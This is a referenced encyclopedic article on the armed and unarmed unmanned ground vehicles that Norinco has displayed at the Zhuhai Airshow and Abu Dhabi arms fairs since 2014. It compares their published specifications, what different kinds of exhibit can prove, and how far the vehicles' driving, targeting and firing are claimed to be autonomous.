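# Norinco's unmanned ground vehicles at the Zhuhai Airshow and other arms fairs

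## What is Norinco, and which unmanned ground vehicles did it first show in 2014?

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard, driven by remote control, its own software or both. Armies want them for dangerous or dull work, such as scouting a street or hauling ammunition to the front. Norinco, China's main maker of tanks and armoured vehicles, has shown UGVs at the Zhuhai Airshow since 2014 and at arms fairs abroad, mostly in the Gulf. Much of what outsiders know about these machines comes from the fairs, so their knowledge depends heavily on what can be proved from an exhibit.

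### Two companies with one name

"Norinco" can mean either China North Industries Group Corporation, a state-owned conglomerate also called Norinco Group, or its subsidiary, China North Industries Corporation. The subsidiary sells the group's weapons to foreign buyers, and Zhao (2014), in *Chinese weapons winning battle for int'l market*, called it the group's "export wing". Iran Watch's *China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO)* dates the subsidiary's founding to 1980. The parent took its present form only in 1999, according to *China North Industries Corporation*, a study by IPIS, a research group that tracks the arms trade. IPIS counted at least 46 member units in the group, including the export company. A Chinese government profile, SASAC's *China North Industries Group Corporation* (2016), put the number at 51, with 276,600 employees at the end of 2015. Defence reporters rarely distinguish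 between parent and subsidiary, and "Norinco" on its own usually means the whole group.

*Self-propelled howitzer unveiled at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2024) describes Norinco as the dominant contractor for the ground force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm institute that ranks arms makers, also calls it China's primary producer of land systems, though its arms revenues fell by 31 per cent in 2024, when corruption allegations led to the delay or cancellation of major Chinese contracts. Norinco is an obvious supplier of armed ground robots for the Chinese army, but the army has not necessarily ordered every vehicle the company exhibits.

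### The Zhuhai show

The Zhuhai Airshow, officially the China International Aviation and Aerospace Exhibition, began in 1996. Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026) and People's Daily's *第十六届中国航展看什么* (2026), a guide to the sixteenth show, mark 2026 as its thirtieth year. It normally takes place every two years in Zhuhai, in the southern province of Guangdong. Despite the name, tanks and guns take up much of it. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, describes it as China's largest arms showcase and the only regular event where the public can see Chinese military hardware up close, "particularly export models".

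Liu Song, a deputy general manager at the export company, told Zhao in 2014 that Norinco had designed many of its products specifically for the overseas market. A military vehicle's appearance at Zhuhai therefore does not necessarily mean that the PLA uses it or plans to.

### Remote control and autonomy

An operator drives a remote-controlled vehicle or fires its weapon over a data link, which carries commands to the vehicle and camera images back. The operator can sit away from danger but must stay within the link's range, which walls and hills shorten.

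Autonomy means that a vehicle carries out a particular function without a person directing it at that moment. A fighting vehicle has at least three functions that matter: driving, which means keeping to a route and avoiding obstacles; finding targets, where software picks out a person or vehicle in the camera picture; and deciding to fire. Any of these can be autonomous without the others. If a vehicle follows a route on a digital map while a soldier aims and fires its gun, its driving is autonomous but its weapon is under remote control. In sales material, "fully autonomous" may refer only to the driving.

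In manned-unmanned teaming, crewed and uncrewed vehicles or aircraft work as one unit and share sensor data and tasks. For example, a crewed vehicle might stay behind a ridge while an uncrewed one drives over it and sends back pictures of the far side.

### What an exhibit can prove

Exhibitors show a vehicle in four main ways, and each supports different conclusions.

A scale model is the weakest evidence because the full-sized version may not exist. It shows that a company wants buyers to know about a design, and roughly what the design looks like. Sometimes the full-sized version does exist. Defense Update's *New UAV designs from AVIC* recorded that at the 2014 show the aircraft maker AVIC displayed a one-fifth model of its Wing Loong I drone while the real aircraft stood outside. Global Times has also reported that Norinco used virtual reality simulations at its displays, which are similarly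 weak evidence.

A full-sized vehicle on display shows that at least one has been built, and visitors can count its wheels and identify its gun. They can't tell whether the engine runs or what the software does. For that, they rely on the placard and the staff, who don't always give details. In 2014 Norinco unveiled the Battle Robot, a small tracked machine armed with a 12-gauge shotgun. According to Army Guide's *UGV-RB Battle Robot*, a Norinco spokesperson said it had a daylight camera and motion sensors that could warn the operator of a threat, but declined to give further details of its performance. In *Chinese Armour At Zhuhai Air Show 2018*, Arthur (2019) reported finding no brochures with specifications for any Norinco product at the 2018 Zhuhai show.

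Arthur describes a large permanent manoeuvre area beside Zhuhai's airport, where the main manufacturers demonstrate armoured vehicles every day. Spectators can see whether a vehicle can move, turn and climb the obstacles on the course, but an uncrewed vehicle looks the same to them whether it is steered by a technician with a radio or by its own computer.

Legal Daily's *采用新能源动力、可联网智能作战，细看航展“无人军团”* (2026), a report on the uncrewed vehicles at the 2026 show, described footage of an eight-wheeled drone carrier in the demonstration area. One of the carrier's three boxes opened by itself to reveal small drones. The vehicle also had five antennas, which an observer suggested might be for steering it, controlling the drones, receiving satellite signals and sending back data.

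Company videos can show things a fairground can't, especially live firing, but the company chooses what to film and what to cut. Cranny-Evans, in *China displays family of unmanned Lynx high-mobility vehicles*, described a Norinco video of people in PLA uniforms operating armed vehicles remotely, apparently with one person driving and another controlling the weapon. Mandal, in *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials*, reported on footage of a larger vehicle firing its 30 mm cannon. Norinco gave no results from the trial, so the footage shows that the gun fires but not whether it hits its target.

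### The 2014 debut

Norinco first showed ground robots at Zhuhai in November 2014. It had already disclosed a four-legged prototype, which BATTLESPACE Updates' *UNMANNED SYSTEMS UPDATE* (2014) reported that September. The robots were not its main attraction at the show, since its announced line-up, listed in Army Recognition's *NORINCO of China presents a wide range of high-tech military equipment* (2014), had six categories, including one for uncrewed aircraft but none for uncrewed ground vehicles.

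Reports from the time disagree on some basic points. The 2014 show was the tenth, according to Global Times' *Land arms draw air show crowds* (2014) and Zhao, but Army Recognition's *Chinese-made Sharp Claw 1 mini UGV Unmanned Ground Vehicle makes its debut* (2014) calls it the eleventh. Shephard Media wrote that Norinco was appearing there for the first time, but the company claimed only that it was taking part for the first time as a sponsor, in People's Daily Online's *Norinco Group to participate in Airshow China for the first time* (2014).

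A set of three machines meant to work together caught reporters' attention. The largest, Sharp Claw 2, is a six-wheeled electric vehicle that carries Sharp Claw 1, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, in a cargo bay at the back. The Chinese army later took Sharp Claw 1 into service, according to Janes' *Norinco's Sharp Claw I UGV in service with Chinese army*. The third is a surveillance quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors.

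Most of the published figures come from two Army Recognition data sheets, *Sharp Claw 1 UGV NORINCO* and *Sharp Claw 2*. Army Guide's *SHARP CLAW 1* adds what reads like Norinco's own sales text, and Popular Science's *China’s New Military Robots Pack More Robots Inside (Starcraft-Style)* gives the same weights. None of these outlets reports taking its own measurements, so the figures are best treated as Norinco's.

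| | Sharp Claw 1 | Sharp Claw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 70 cm long, 60 cm high (Army Recognition) | Dimensions left blank (Army Recognition) |
| Weight | 120 kg (Army Recognition, Popular Science) | 1,000 kg (Army Recognition); 1 ton (Popular Science) |
| Armament | One 7.62 mm machine gun (Army Recognition, Army Guide) | One 7.62 mm machine gun (Army Recognition) |
| Top speed | 9 km/h (Army Recognition) | 30 km/h on roads, 10 km/h off them (Army Recognition) |
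| Range | 6 km (Army Recognition) | 50 km (Army Recognition) |
| Endurance | 2 hours (Army Recognition); over 2 hours (Army Guide) | 4 hours (Army Recognition) |

At 9 km/h, Sharp Claw 1 would cover its 6 km in 40 minutes, so it must stand still for most of a two-hour mission. This fits one of the uses given in StrategyPage's *Armor* (2020), as a stationary sentry that watches by day and night. Sources disagree on its control range. Army Guide lists more than 0.8 km by radio, with a clear line of sight, and more than 0.1 km by cable, while Army Recognition gives the same two numbers as maximums.

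Army Recognition describes Sharp Claw 2's 50 km figure inconsistently. Its data sheet lists the figure as a cruising range, but its *Norinco presents its SHARP CLAW 2 Unmanned Ground Vehicle at ISNR 2016* (2016) calls it a combat radius, which would mean driving 50 km out and 50 km back. To do that in four hours, the vehicle would have to average 25 km/h, close to its top speed on a road, with no time left for the mission. The figure is much more likely to be a cruising range. Sources also disagree about armour, with Popular Science describing Sharp Claw 2 as armoured and StrategyPage describing it as unarmoured.

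### How the three machines were meant to work together

The small Sharp Claw 1 robot can climb stairs and fit through a doorway, but its battery would run out long before it reached a distant fight, so Sharp Claw 2 carries it there.

Each published account describes only part of the process, so the order of the steps here is inferred. First, Sharp Claw 2 drives to the area carrying the other two machines. An operator can steer it remotely, or it can follow a path on a digital map, according to Army Recognition. The quadcopter then takes off to look around. Next, Sharp Claw 1 rolls off the truck bed, as Popular Science describes it, and heads for a building, cave or tunnel that soldiers would rather not enter first. Its camera unit can detect targets up to about a kilometre away, and its gun has a range of 500 metres. A soldier with a wearable control unit watches the pictures and fires the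 gun remotely. Popular Science said the robot had some autonomous functions, such as reconnaissance, but still required a human operator.

Sharp Claw 2 may also act as a radio relay when parked. ARMSNET's *Sharp Claw II Chinese 6x6 Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV)*, an entry in an anonymous equipment database, describes it as a relay station with two control systems, one for the quadcopter and one for Sharp Claw 1, effective out to 2,500 metres. Once empty, the cargo bay doubles as the drone's landing pad. A relay would help overcome Sharp Claw 1's short radio range, since the carrier could wait outside a building and pass signals on. But the same entry classes this six-wheeled vehicle as tracked and dates its introduction to 2018, four years after reporters photographed it in Zhuhai, so the 2,500-metre figure needs a better source, even though the relay role is plausible.

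Defense Update's *Airshow China Photo Report* adds that Sharp Claw 2 was meant to move alongside crewed units and take on their riskier tasks, which would make the set an early case of manned-unmanned teaming. Norinco presented the design this way, but neither Defense Update nor Army Recognition reported seeing the small robot leave its carrier at the show.

### The Crew Task Support platform

The other notable vehicle of 2014 was the Crew Task Support Unmanned Mobile Platform, a six-wheeled all-terrain vehicle for carrying a squad's weapons and supplies. Its suggested missions included moving ammunition, caring for casualties and patrolling borders. Army Recognition's *Chinese Defense Company NORINCO introduces Crew Task Support UGV at AirShow China* (2014) called it "very similar" to the Squad Mission Support System (SMSS), a robotic load carrier that the American company Lockheed Martin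 had developed for infantry. The two vehicles are similar in shape and purpose, but this is little evidence that their software is comparable.

Army Recognition describes a hybrid power system and a chassis without suspension, riding on very soft tyres. The vehicle steers by running the wheels on one side faster than those on the other. ARMSNET's *Crew Task Support Unmanned Mobile Platform (CTSUMP) Chinese 6x6 Unmanned Ground Vehicle* gives a length of 3.2 metres, a width of 1.7 metres, a height of 1.5 metres, a top speed of 35 km/h and a payload of 600 kg. It also lists daylight and infrared cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to the database, the platform can carry seven or eight people, but eight people averaging 75 kg would use up the whole payload, leaving none for weapons or other equipment.

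The reports agree on three of the four driving modes Norinco offered: remote control, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Army Recognition calls the fourth "accompanying drive", an English phrase that could mean either that a person drives from on board, as Defense Update took it, or that the vehicle follows soldiers by itself, as ARMSNET reported.

The platform's maker is somewhat uncertain. Two of the three reports from the show, in Army Recognition and Defense Update, attribute it to Norinco. The third, in Popular Science, names China South Industries Group, a separate state arms company that was also a first-time sponsor in 2014 and was showing its own unmanned reconnaissance vehicles. The two groups later presented a family of uncrewed vehicles together, so some overlap between them would not be surprising.

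## Which vehicles has Norinco shown since then, in Zhuhai and abroad?

Sharp Claw 2 appeared at the International Exhibition for National Security and Resilience (ISNR) in Abu Dhabi in March 2016, sixteen months after its Zhuhai debut. Norinco offered the one-tonne vehicle for reconnaissance, patrols, assault and transport, and Army Recognition listed the same weight and top speed as in 2014. Three other Norinco vehicles later made their foreign debuts in Abu Dhabi.

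Norinco showed an improved Sharp Claw 1 at Zhuhai in 2018. Arthur found no Norinco brochures with specifications at that show, so it is hard to say what the company had improved.

Norinco unveiled its next family of vehicles, remotely operated versions of the six-wheeled Lynx all-terrain vehicle, in a video it posted on the Chinese social network Weibo on 15 October 2021. Cranny-Evans (2021) reported that only some versions were armed and that Norinco unveiled them jointly with China South Industries Group. FORCE's *Unmanned aerial systems, both armed and unarmed, take centre stage* credits China South with its own exhibit at a Zhuhai show after 2020, a light vehicle that could launch up to 18 drones, so not every drone-launching vehicle at Zhuhai is Norinco's.

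### The VU-T10 and the VT5U

The VU-T10, a tracked vehicle of 11 tonnes, was much larger than the earlier vehicles. Norinco made it the centrepiece of its stand at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, in 2023. Shephard Media's *IDEX 2023* describes a remote-controlled turret with a 30 mm cannon, a 7.62 mm machine gun and banks of smoke grenade launchers. Buyers could add a pod of Red Arrow 12 guided anti-tank missiles for targets beyond the cannon's range. The turret has two stabilised sights, one of them on the roof with an all-round view, and separate cameras show the operators the vehicle's surroundings.

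According to Norinco, the VU-T10 has a top road speed of 60 km/h and enough battery charge for a mission of up to four hours. The operators sit in a control station on a wheeled vehicle up to 10 km away, or 15 km if a drone relays the signal. At top speed the VU-T10 would cover 10 km in ten minutes, so the control vehicle would have to follow it in a fast advance, which is presumably why the station is on wheels. Norinco listed the VU-T10's missions as reconnaissance, surveillance, patrol and strike, either alone or alongside crewed combat vehicles.

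In November 2024 Norinco showed the VU-T10 and the VT5U, an unmanned light tank, at Zhuhai. Global Times' *Chinese tank maker stresses UAV threats with anti-drone modules, electronic warfare vehicles* (2024) lists both among the featured items in a display of 225 pieces of equipment, 68 of them new to the show. It does not include the VT5U's weight or armament, or whether the tank was one of the 68.

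The VT5U's name suggests a link to the VT5, a crewed light tank that Norinco showed at Zhuhai in 2016. Popular Science's *The new exoskeletons, tanks and ATVs that China will bring* gives the VT5's weight as 33 to 36 tons, depending on how much extra armour it carries. If the VT5U uses the same hull, it weighs roughly three times as much as the VU-T10, though it could be somewhat lighter because a tank without a crew needs less armour.

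Norinco presented its 2024 exhibits as parts of one force, which it called a "digitally empowered combined arms brigade combat system". Cheng Ziheng, a company spokesperson, told Global Times that large-scale troop battles had become rare and that soldiers now scatter over wide areas. Uncrewed vehicles would suit that kind of war, since a thinly spread force has fewer people in each place, but Cheng's published remarks are mostly about defending tanks against small drones.

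### Two tracked vehicles at UMEX, January 2026

In January 2026 Norinco unveiled the Sharp Claw VU-T2 at UMEX, Abu Dhabi's exhibition for unmanned systems. The tracked vehicle is more than twice as heavy as Sharp Claw 2. According to Army Recognition's *China Advances Sharp Claw VU-T2 Tracked UGV Toward Future Ground Combat*, it weighs about 2.1 tonnes and is 2.6 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 2 metres high. The vehicle on display had a 12.7 mm machine gun and a launcher for BA-5 missiles, a combination that Army Recognition expected to work against infantry and light vehicles.

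Norinco lists the VU-T2's roles as close reconnaissance, covert surveillance, emergency assault, search and suppression, guard duty, relaying communications, carrying supplies and counter-terrorism. Two people operate it, from up to 1.5 km away with a portable terminal or about 3 km with a larger control station. This range is much shorter than the VU-T10's, so the vehicle would have to work close to the soldiers it supports.

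The electric or hybrid drive gives a top road speed of 40 km/h. Norinco lists the vehicle's endurance in electric mode as more than 100 km, or more than 20 hours, at 15 to 20 km/h. These figures are inconsistent if the vehicle keeps moving, because it would cover 300 km in 20 hours at 15 km/h. Perhaps the 20 hours include long periods of standing still with the sensors on, as on guard duty.

Norinco's other new vehicle at UMEX was a tracked mine clearer, which it showed only as a 1:10 scale model. Army Recognition's *China Reveals New Tracked Unmanned Mine Clearing Vehicle at UMEX 2026* describes a front end that takes five tools, including a bulldozer blade and a tiller, whose rotating chisels dig up and destroy buried mines. The article calls two of the others a "Katkov" trawl and a "Boikova" sweeper. These names appear to be Russian adjectives rather than surnames, and to refer to a roller,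 which sets mines off by its weight, and a flail, which beats the ground. A small arm on top of the vehicle moves light obstacles and vegetation.

Army Recognition reports that the mine clearer's blade is 1.8 metres wide. A battle tank is more than three metres wide, so if the other tools are similar in width to the blade, the vehicle would need at least two passes to open a lane for tanks, but only one for soldiers on foot. Army Recognition doesn't give the vehicle's weight and only presumes that it would be remotely controlled or semi-autonomous.

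### The ground vehicles of Zhuhai 2026

The sixteenth Zhuhai show opened on 7 December 2026. China Military's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026) counted over 460 items in the Weaponry Hall, more than 30 per cent of them new or upgraded. Norinco's 2024 display had about the same share of new items but was half the size. CGTN's *Ground equipment, unmanned systems rehearse ahead of Airshow China* (2026) reported that some of the uncrewed vehicles drove in rehearsals in the outdoor demonstration area, along with battle tanks and infantry fighting vehicles.

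A tracked launcher for loitering munitions was among the most heavily armed of the new vehicles. A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until an operator sends it into a target or it attacks one on its own. The launcher has two multi-tube pods holding dozens of light munitions, and Legal Daily compared it to a rocket launcher because it can fire many of them in a short time. The munitions can search an area more than ten kilometres across. For self-defence, the vehicle has a 12.7 mm machine gun in a remote weapon station, a mount that an operator aims and fires from a distance using cameras.

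The eight-wheeled drone carrier, which opened one of its boxes of drones in the demonstration area, seems designed to avoid detection. Chinese military enthusiasts nicknamed it "little eight-wheeler" after its four pairs of small, quiet tyres. Wang Liyu, a commentator quoted in Legal Daily, said its low, compact body and electric or hybrid eight-wheel drive make it good off-road and hard to detect. Wang was judging from footage and apparently did not know whether the drive was electric or hybrid.

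Two six-wheeled vehicles stood inside the Weaponry Hall. According to Huanqiu's *无人战车自带无人机蜂群* (2026), a news report on the exhibits, each carried 16 small attack drones with armour-piercing warheads. Several drones can take off at once, search a wide area and attack separate targets while the vehicle's operators stay elsewhere. Huanqiu also described a larger six-wheeler with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. Its turret has an optical sensor and a small radar, which help it find low-flying drones.

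Outside, a very small anti-tank vehicle reversed into a parking space next to several much larger ones. The small vehicle carries an improved version of the Red Arrow 73, a first-generation Chinese anti-tank missile, while the large ones have medium-calibre automatic cannon and the heavier Red Arrow 12. Wang, judging from a video in which the vehicles only parked together, thought the two sizes could fight as a team. The small vehicle would scout ahead and could hit field fortifications or light armour about 3,000 metres away. It would also relay its observations to the heavy vehicles, which have the firepower to fight modern battle tanks.

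Chinese state television has shown another vehicle, a four-wheeled "drone killer". Its belt-fed gun fires a spray of shot at targets up to 100 metres away, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Karpenko (2026) in *Китай представил наземных роботов с 93-мм ракетницами и гранатометами*. With such a short range, it could protect itself and whatever was next to it, but not a whole column of vehicles.

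### Are the 2026 vehicles Norinco's?

Neither Legal Daily nor Huanqiu names the maker of any of these vehicles. The show also had more exhibitors of ground equipment than before, because the Chinese army set up its own indoor area for the first time and the organisers opened a separate zone for unmanned systems, Global Times reported.

The six-wheeled vehicles are very probably Norinco Group's, given their location in the Weaponry Hall. The hall's Chinese name, 中国兵器馆, contains the first four characters of the group's own name, and a group spokesman, Ben Chi, presented the hall's exhibits in CCTV News' *视频丨珠海航展12月7日起举办 超三成展品上新 有这些亮点* (2026). The vehicles are not necessarily designs that the group developed before 2025, however, for reasons explained in the discussion of the robot wolves below.

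The evidence that Norinco made the vehicles shown outdoors is weaker. The cannon and Red Arrow 12 missiles on the heavy anti-tank vehicles match the weapons that Norinco offered on the VU-T10, and Legal Daily jokingly called them the small vehicle's big brothers from the same school, which hints at a common maker. There are no such clues for the loitering-munition launcher or the eight-wheeled carrier. Norinco is a likely maker of both, but China South was putting drone launchers on light vehicles some years earlier.

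### The robot wolves and their carrier

The armed four-legged robots, or "wolves", at the 2024 show were China South's, not Norinco's, according to Global Times' *China's military robo-wolves unveiled at Airshow China 2024* (2024). In 2026, however, China National Radio's *机器狼升级！* (2026) reported upgraded wolves on Norinco Group's stand, and CCTV's *“狼”扛枪、“虎”扛炮！* (2026) called them part of the group's robot family.

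A corporate reorganisation probably explains the move. In June 2025 Jianshe Industry Group (Yunnan), a listed subsidiary of China South, told investors that the Chinese government had approved a plan to split up China South. The car business would become a separate state company, and the government would transfer its shares in the rest to Norinco Group. Jianshe warned that the legal steps were still to come. The wolves' change of stand suggests that the transfer went ahead, but does not prove it. If it did, Norinco's 2026 display included products that would have counted as a rival's in 2024, and some of the display's growth may come from the reorganisation rather than new engineering.

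The wolves also had a new vehicle, the "wolf den", an uncrewed wheeled carrier that takes several of them to a dangerous area and releases them. According to China National Radio, the carrier covers the distance, and the wolves go into alleys, ruins and stairways where wheels are little use. The same carrier becomes a "beehive" when it carries long-endurance drones or small piloted attack drones instead. Ben Chi said in Voice of China's *中国机器狼又进化了！* (2026) that the wolves could carry an automatic rifle, rockets or even a small, light missile.

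Norinco Group's other legged robots in 2026 included a "spider" and a "tiger". According to Karpenko, the tiger had two 93 mm rocket launchers and a 25 mm automatic grenade launcher, which is much more firepower than any of the group's ground robots had in 2014.

The table lists the main vehicles since 2014, leaving out the legged robots. A dash means that the source gives no information.

| Vehicle | Fair | Form of display | Weight | Armament or load | Source |
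|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp Claw 2 | ISNR 2016 | Vehicle | 1 tonne | – | Army Recognition |
| VU-T10 | IDEX 2023, Zhuhai 2024 | On Norinco's stand | 11 tonnes | 30 mm cannon, 7.62 mm machine gun, optional Red Arrow 12 missiles | Shephard Media |
| VT5U | Zhuhai 2024 | On display, form not stated | – | – | Global Times |
| VU-T2 | UMEX 2026 | Vehicle | 2.1 tonnes | 12.7 mm machine gun, BA-5 missiles | Army Recognition |
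| Mine clearer | UMEX 2026 | 1:10 model | – | Five clearing tools | Army Recognition |
| Loitering-munition launcher (maker not named) | Zhuhai 2026 | Vehicle | – | Dozens of munitions, 12.7 mm machine gun | Legal Daily |
| Eight-wheeled drone carrier (maker not named) | Zhuhai 2026 | Driving demonstration | – | Three boxes of small drones | Legal Daily |
| Six-wheeled drone carriers (maker not named) | Zhuhai 2026 | Two vehicles in the hall | – | 16 attack drones each | Huanqiu |
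| Large six-wheeler (maker not named) | Zhuhai 2026 | Vehicle in the hall | – | Cannon, anti-tank missiles | Huanqiu |
| Small anti-tank vehicle (maker not named) | Zhuhai 2026 | Vehicle outdoors | – | Improved Red Arrow 73 missiles | Legal Daily |
| Heavy anti-tank vehicles (maker not named) | Zhuhai 2026 | Vehicles outdoors | – | Medium-calibre cannon, Red Arrow 12 missiles | Legal Daily |

### What changed in twelve years

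Norinco seems to have added a heavy class of vehicle while keeping the light one. The largest vehicle in the 2014 Sharp Claw set weighed a tonne, and by 2024 Norinco was showing an 11-tonne vehicle and an uncrewed tank. But in 2026 it went back to about two tonnes with the VU-T2, and the smallest anti-tank vehicle at Zhuhai was much smaller than the vehicles beside it.

Firepower rose more steadily. The weakest of the 2014 machines, the Battle Robot, carried a shotgun, which Altair's *Zhuhai 2014* (2014) identifies as an 18.5 mm QBS 09. The Sharp Claws had rifle-calibre machine guns. Those weapons are useful against people at a few hundred metres. The VU-T10's cannon and missiles can destroy armoured vehicles, and loitering munitions can reach targets that nobody near the launcher can see.

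Norinco used electric drive from the start, in Sharp Claw 2, but batteries can now move much larger vehicles. Norinco claims four hours of endurance for the VU-T10, the same as for Sharp Claw 2, although the VU-T10 weighs eleven times as much. Wang told Legal Daily that the new vehicles of 2026 commonly had electric or hybrid systems, and credited China's mature civilian electric-car technology, which suits small and medium-sized military vehicles. Electric drive appeals to armies because it makes vehicles smaller and quieter and reduces the heat they give off.

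The biggest change is in what the vehicles carry. In 2014 Sharp Claw 2 carried one quadcopter for reconnaissance. The six-wheelers of 2026 each carry 16 drones as their main weapon. Crewed vehicles are getting drones too. Ben Chi told CCTV News that the new VT4B battle tank carries them and can network with uncrewed equipment in the air and on the ground. The wolf den is closer to the original idea. Like Sharp Claw 2, it is a wheeled carrier for smaller armed robots that can go where it can't, but it carries a pack of them instead of one.

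## How much can the vehicles do without an operator, by Norinco's own account?

Norinco claims a fair amount of autonomy in driving, less in finding targets and almost none in firing. Its spokespeople say a person operates the armed vehicles by remote control in combat. The only weapon reported to attack by itself is a loitering munition launched from a ground vehicle at the 2026 show, and it is uncertain who made the vehicle.

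Only a product text for Sharp Claw 1 and a 2022 advertisement present these claims in Norinco's own words. Spokespeople have described the VT5U and the VU-T10, and most of the other claims are journalists' paraphrases of exhibition material. The anonymous ARMSNET database, the weakest of these sources, adds details on several vehicles.

### Driving

The Sharp Claw 1 product text on Army Guide lists an "autonomous safety design in weapon firing and traveling". This might mean only that the robot stops before it hits something and locks its gun when there is a fault. Army Recognition (2014) wrote of "autonomous safe driving", which sounds more like a robot that navigates by itself.

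Norinco was more specific about an unmanned Lynx, the CS/VP16B, at IDEX in February 2025. The vehicle carries supplies or evacuates up to two wounded soldiers. According to Army Recognition's *China expands its Lynx family with the new CS/VP16B 6x6 unmanned all-terrain*, it has an "autonomous driving speed" of 50 km/h and a remote-control range of 2 km. It can travel 200 km in total, so on a long supply run it would have to drive itself most of the way or have its operator travel with it. Army Recognition doesn't report what kind of ground the 50 km/h applies to, and the vehicle may drive itself much more slowly in a wood than on a clear track.

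The driving software apparently came from Landship, a Chongqing company that develops self-driving systems. Landship said it had displayed a vehicle called the Xingji P60 at the same fair, and Asia Times reported that online footage showed this vehicle on Norinco's stand under the name CS/VP16B. Landship said it had combined its civilian driving software with large language models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek so that the vehicle could process information and make decisions efficiently. That is too vague to establish what the language models did. Landship's white paper scheduled the installation of DeepSeek's R1 model on a Huawei computing system for March 2025, after the fair, so the vehicle in Abu Dhabi may not have had that model.

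According to Army Recognition's paraphrase of Norinco's exhibition material, the VU-T2 offers "autonomous or semi-autonomous navigation over extended distances". The vehicle combines lidar, cameras and radar with digital maps and inertial navigation, which estimates position from the vehicle's own movements and so works without satellite signals. The maps supply a route, and the lidar, cameras and radar can detect obstacles. But "autonomous or semi-autonomous" covers a wide range, and a semi-autonomous vehicle might need a person to take over whenever it meets an obstacle such as a ditch.

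The VU-T2's control range also limits how useful autonomous driving is. At its average off-road speed of about 20 km/h, the vehicle would pass the 3 km limit of its larger control station in nine minutes. It might continue along its route, but an operator could not aim its machine gun without a signal relay.

Saw Tiger, a four-wheeled Norinco vehicle, is the only one with separate published speeds for driving with and without an operator. ARMSNET lists 20 to 30 km/h under remote control but only "more than 10" when it drives itself. If those figures are right, the 50 km/h claimed for the CS/VP16B looks ambitious.

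The only vehicle said to follow a leader is the Crew Task Support platform of 2014. The ARMSNET database lists this mode as "follower behavior", separately from waypoint navigation, in which the vehicle drives between points marked in advance. Following is easier because the person in front has already chosen a passable route. According to ARMSNET, the platform also had obstacle sensors, but it is not clear whether it could steer around an obstacle or would simply stop.

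### Finding and tracking targets

Targeting software can detect that something is there, identify what it is, and track it as it moves so that the gunner doesn't lose it. According to Army Recognition, the VU-T2's sensors allow it to detect and identify still or moving targets ahead of it. "Identify" could mean telling a truck from a tank, or the far harder task of telling an enemy's truck from a farmer's. Army Recognition gives no detection distance or error rate.

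ARMSNET's *VU-T10 Chinese Tracked Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV)* reports a claim that the VU-T10 has "object-tracking and detection capabilities". It also lists a lidar, a millimetre-wave radar and a receiver for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. A vehicle that people always steered by camera would need a lidar less, so Norinco may intend the VU-T10 to drive itself some of the time, as ARMSNET suggests.

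Norinco's most direct statement is in an advertisement for the Indo Defence fair, which offered armies a "Manned-Unmanned Teaming Collaborative Combat System" (Norinco, 2022). The system's "AI-powered situational awareness" uses deep learning to "assist" with analysing data and recognising and identifying targets. The word "assist" suggests that a person can reject the software's results. However, the advertisement describes a network of vehicles and drones, so the software need not be on any particular ground vehicle.

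### Firing

Norinco's 2021 video of the unmanned Lynx vehicles is the best evidence of who fires. In it, one person apparently drove and another controlled the weapon. According to Cranny-Evans (2021), each operator had a transmitter in a backpack and a large handheld controller, with a display showing the state of the vehicle's systems.

The weapons in the video required different amounts of human work. One Lynx had a 40 mm gun and two guided-missile launchers, and fired directly at a target. Another launched a salvo of 107 mm rockets by remote control from a 12-tube launcher, and carried a reload in the middle of the vehicle. A third raised a 120 mm mortar into firing position automatically, but Cranny-Evans saw no mechanism for loading or firing it and concluded that soldiers would still have to be involved. An air-defence version had four missiles and two radars, one to detect targets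 and one to engage them.

The VT5U is a crewed tank with a remote-control option. Norinco showed it at Zhuhai in 2022, with the VT5's 105 mm gun and places for a crew of three. In *Nation builds first remote-controlled tank* (Zhao, 2022), Norinco spokesperson Cheng Ziheng said that before entering a street battle or a minefield, the crew would climb out, move somewhere safer and use handheld devices "to manipulate their tank to continue fighting". Cheng said they could also send the empty tank under fire to rescue wounded comrades. A larger control station, mounted on another armoured vehicle, would let them control the tank from farther away.

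In *China unveils VT5U optionally unmanned driving version of VT5 light tank*, Army Recognition doubted that the crew could fight this way. It counted four cameras on the hull and four on the turret, enough for remote driving, but saw no sign of the optics needed to control all firing from outside. Chinese state television also called the tank an unmanned driving version of the VT5. Pictures of the outside can't rule out remote firing, because the gunner's ordinary sight might be able to send its image over the data link. The VT5 also has an autoloader, so nobody would need to be inside to reload the gun. Cheng's claim is plausible, but neither report describes anyone firing the gun remotely.

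Cheng presented the crewless VU-T10 in 2024 as a remote-controlled weapon whose operators sit in a separate control vehicle. According to Huanqiu, he put its control range at 25 km with a drone relaying the signal, up from the 15 km Norinco gave in early 2023. Without a relay, Norinco gives a range of 10 km, but ARMSNET gives only 800 metres in a direct line of sight. Hills and buildings are unlikely to explain this difference, since ARMSNET's figure already assumes a clear line of sight. Huanqiu did not report what the vehicle does when it loses the signal.

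These control arrangements keep soldiers out of danger, but they don't obviously reduce the number needed. ARMSNET lists two or three operators for the VU-T10, about the same as the VT5's crew of three, and the VU-T2 needs two. If the software could drive reliably, one person might be enough, or one team might control several vehicles. Norinco's staffing is a reason to doubt that it trusts the software to do that yet.

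It is often unclear who must authorise a shot. Army Recognition reports that the VU-T2's two operators command it remotely, but not whether one of them must approve each burst or missile. Legal Daily described the weapons on the anti-tank vehicles at the 2026 show, but not who fires them. The CS/VP16B on display in 2025 was a transport vehicle, so the question applies only to the armed versions of the Lynx.

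Norinco's 2022 advertisement lists "man-in-the-loop decision-making" as a strength of crewed systems, alongside mobility and firepower, and credits uncrewed ones with endurance and "zero-fatality". "Man-in-the-loop" normally means that a system waits for a person's decision before it acts. Here it describes what people contribute to a mixed force, and doesn't commit Norinco to making every uncrewed weapon wait for approval.

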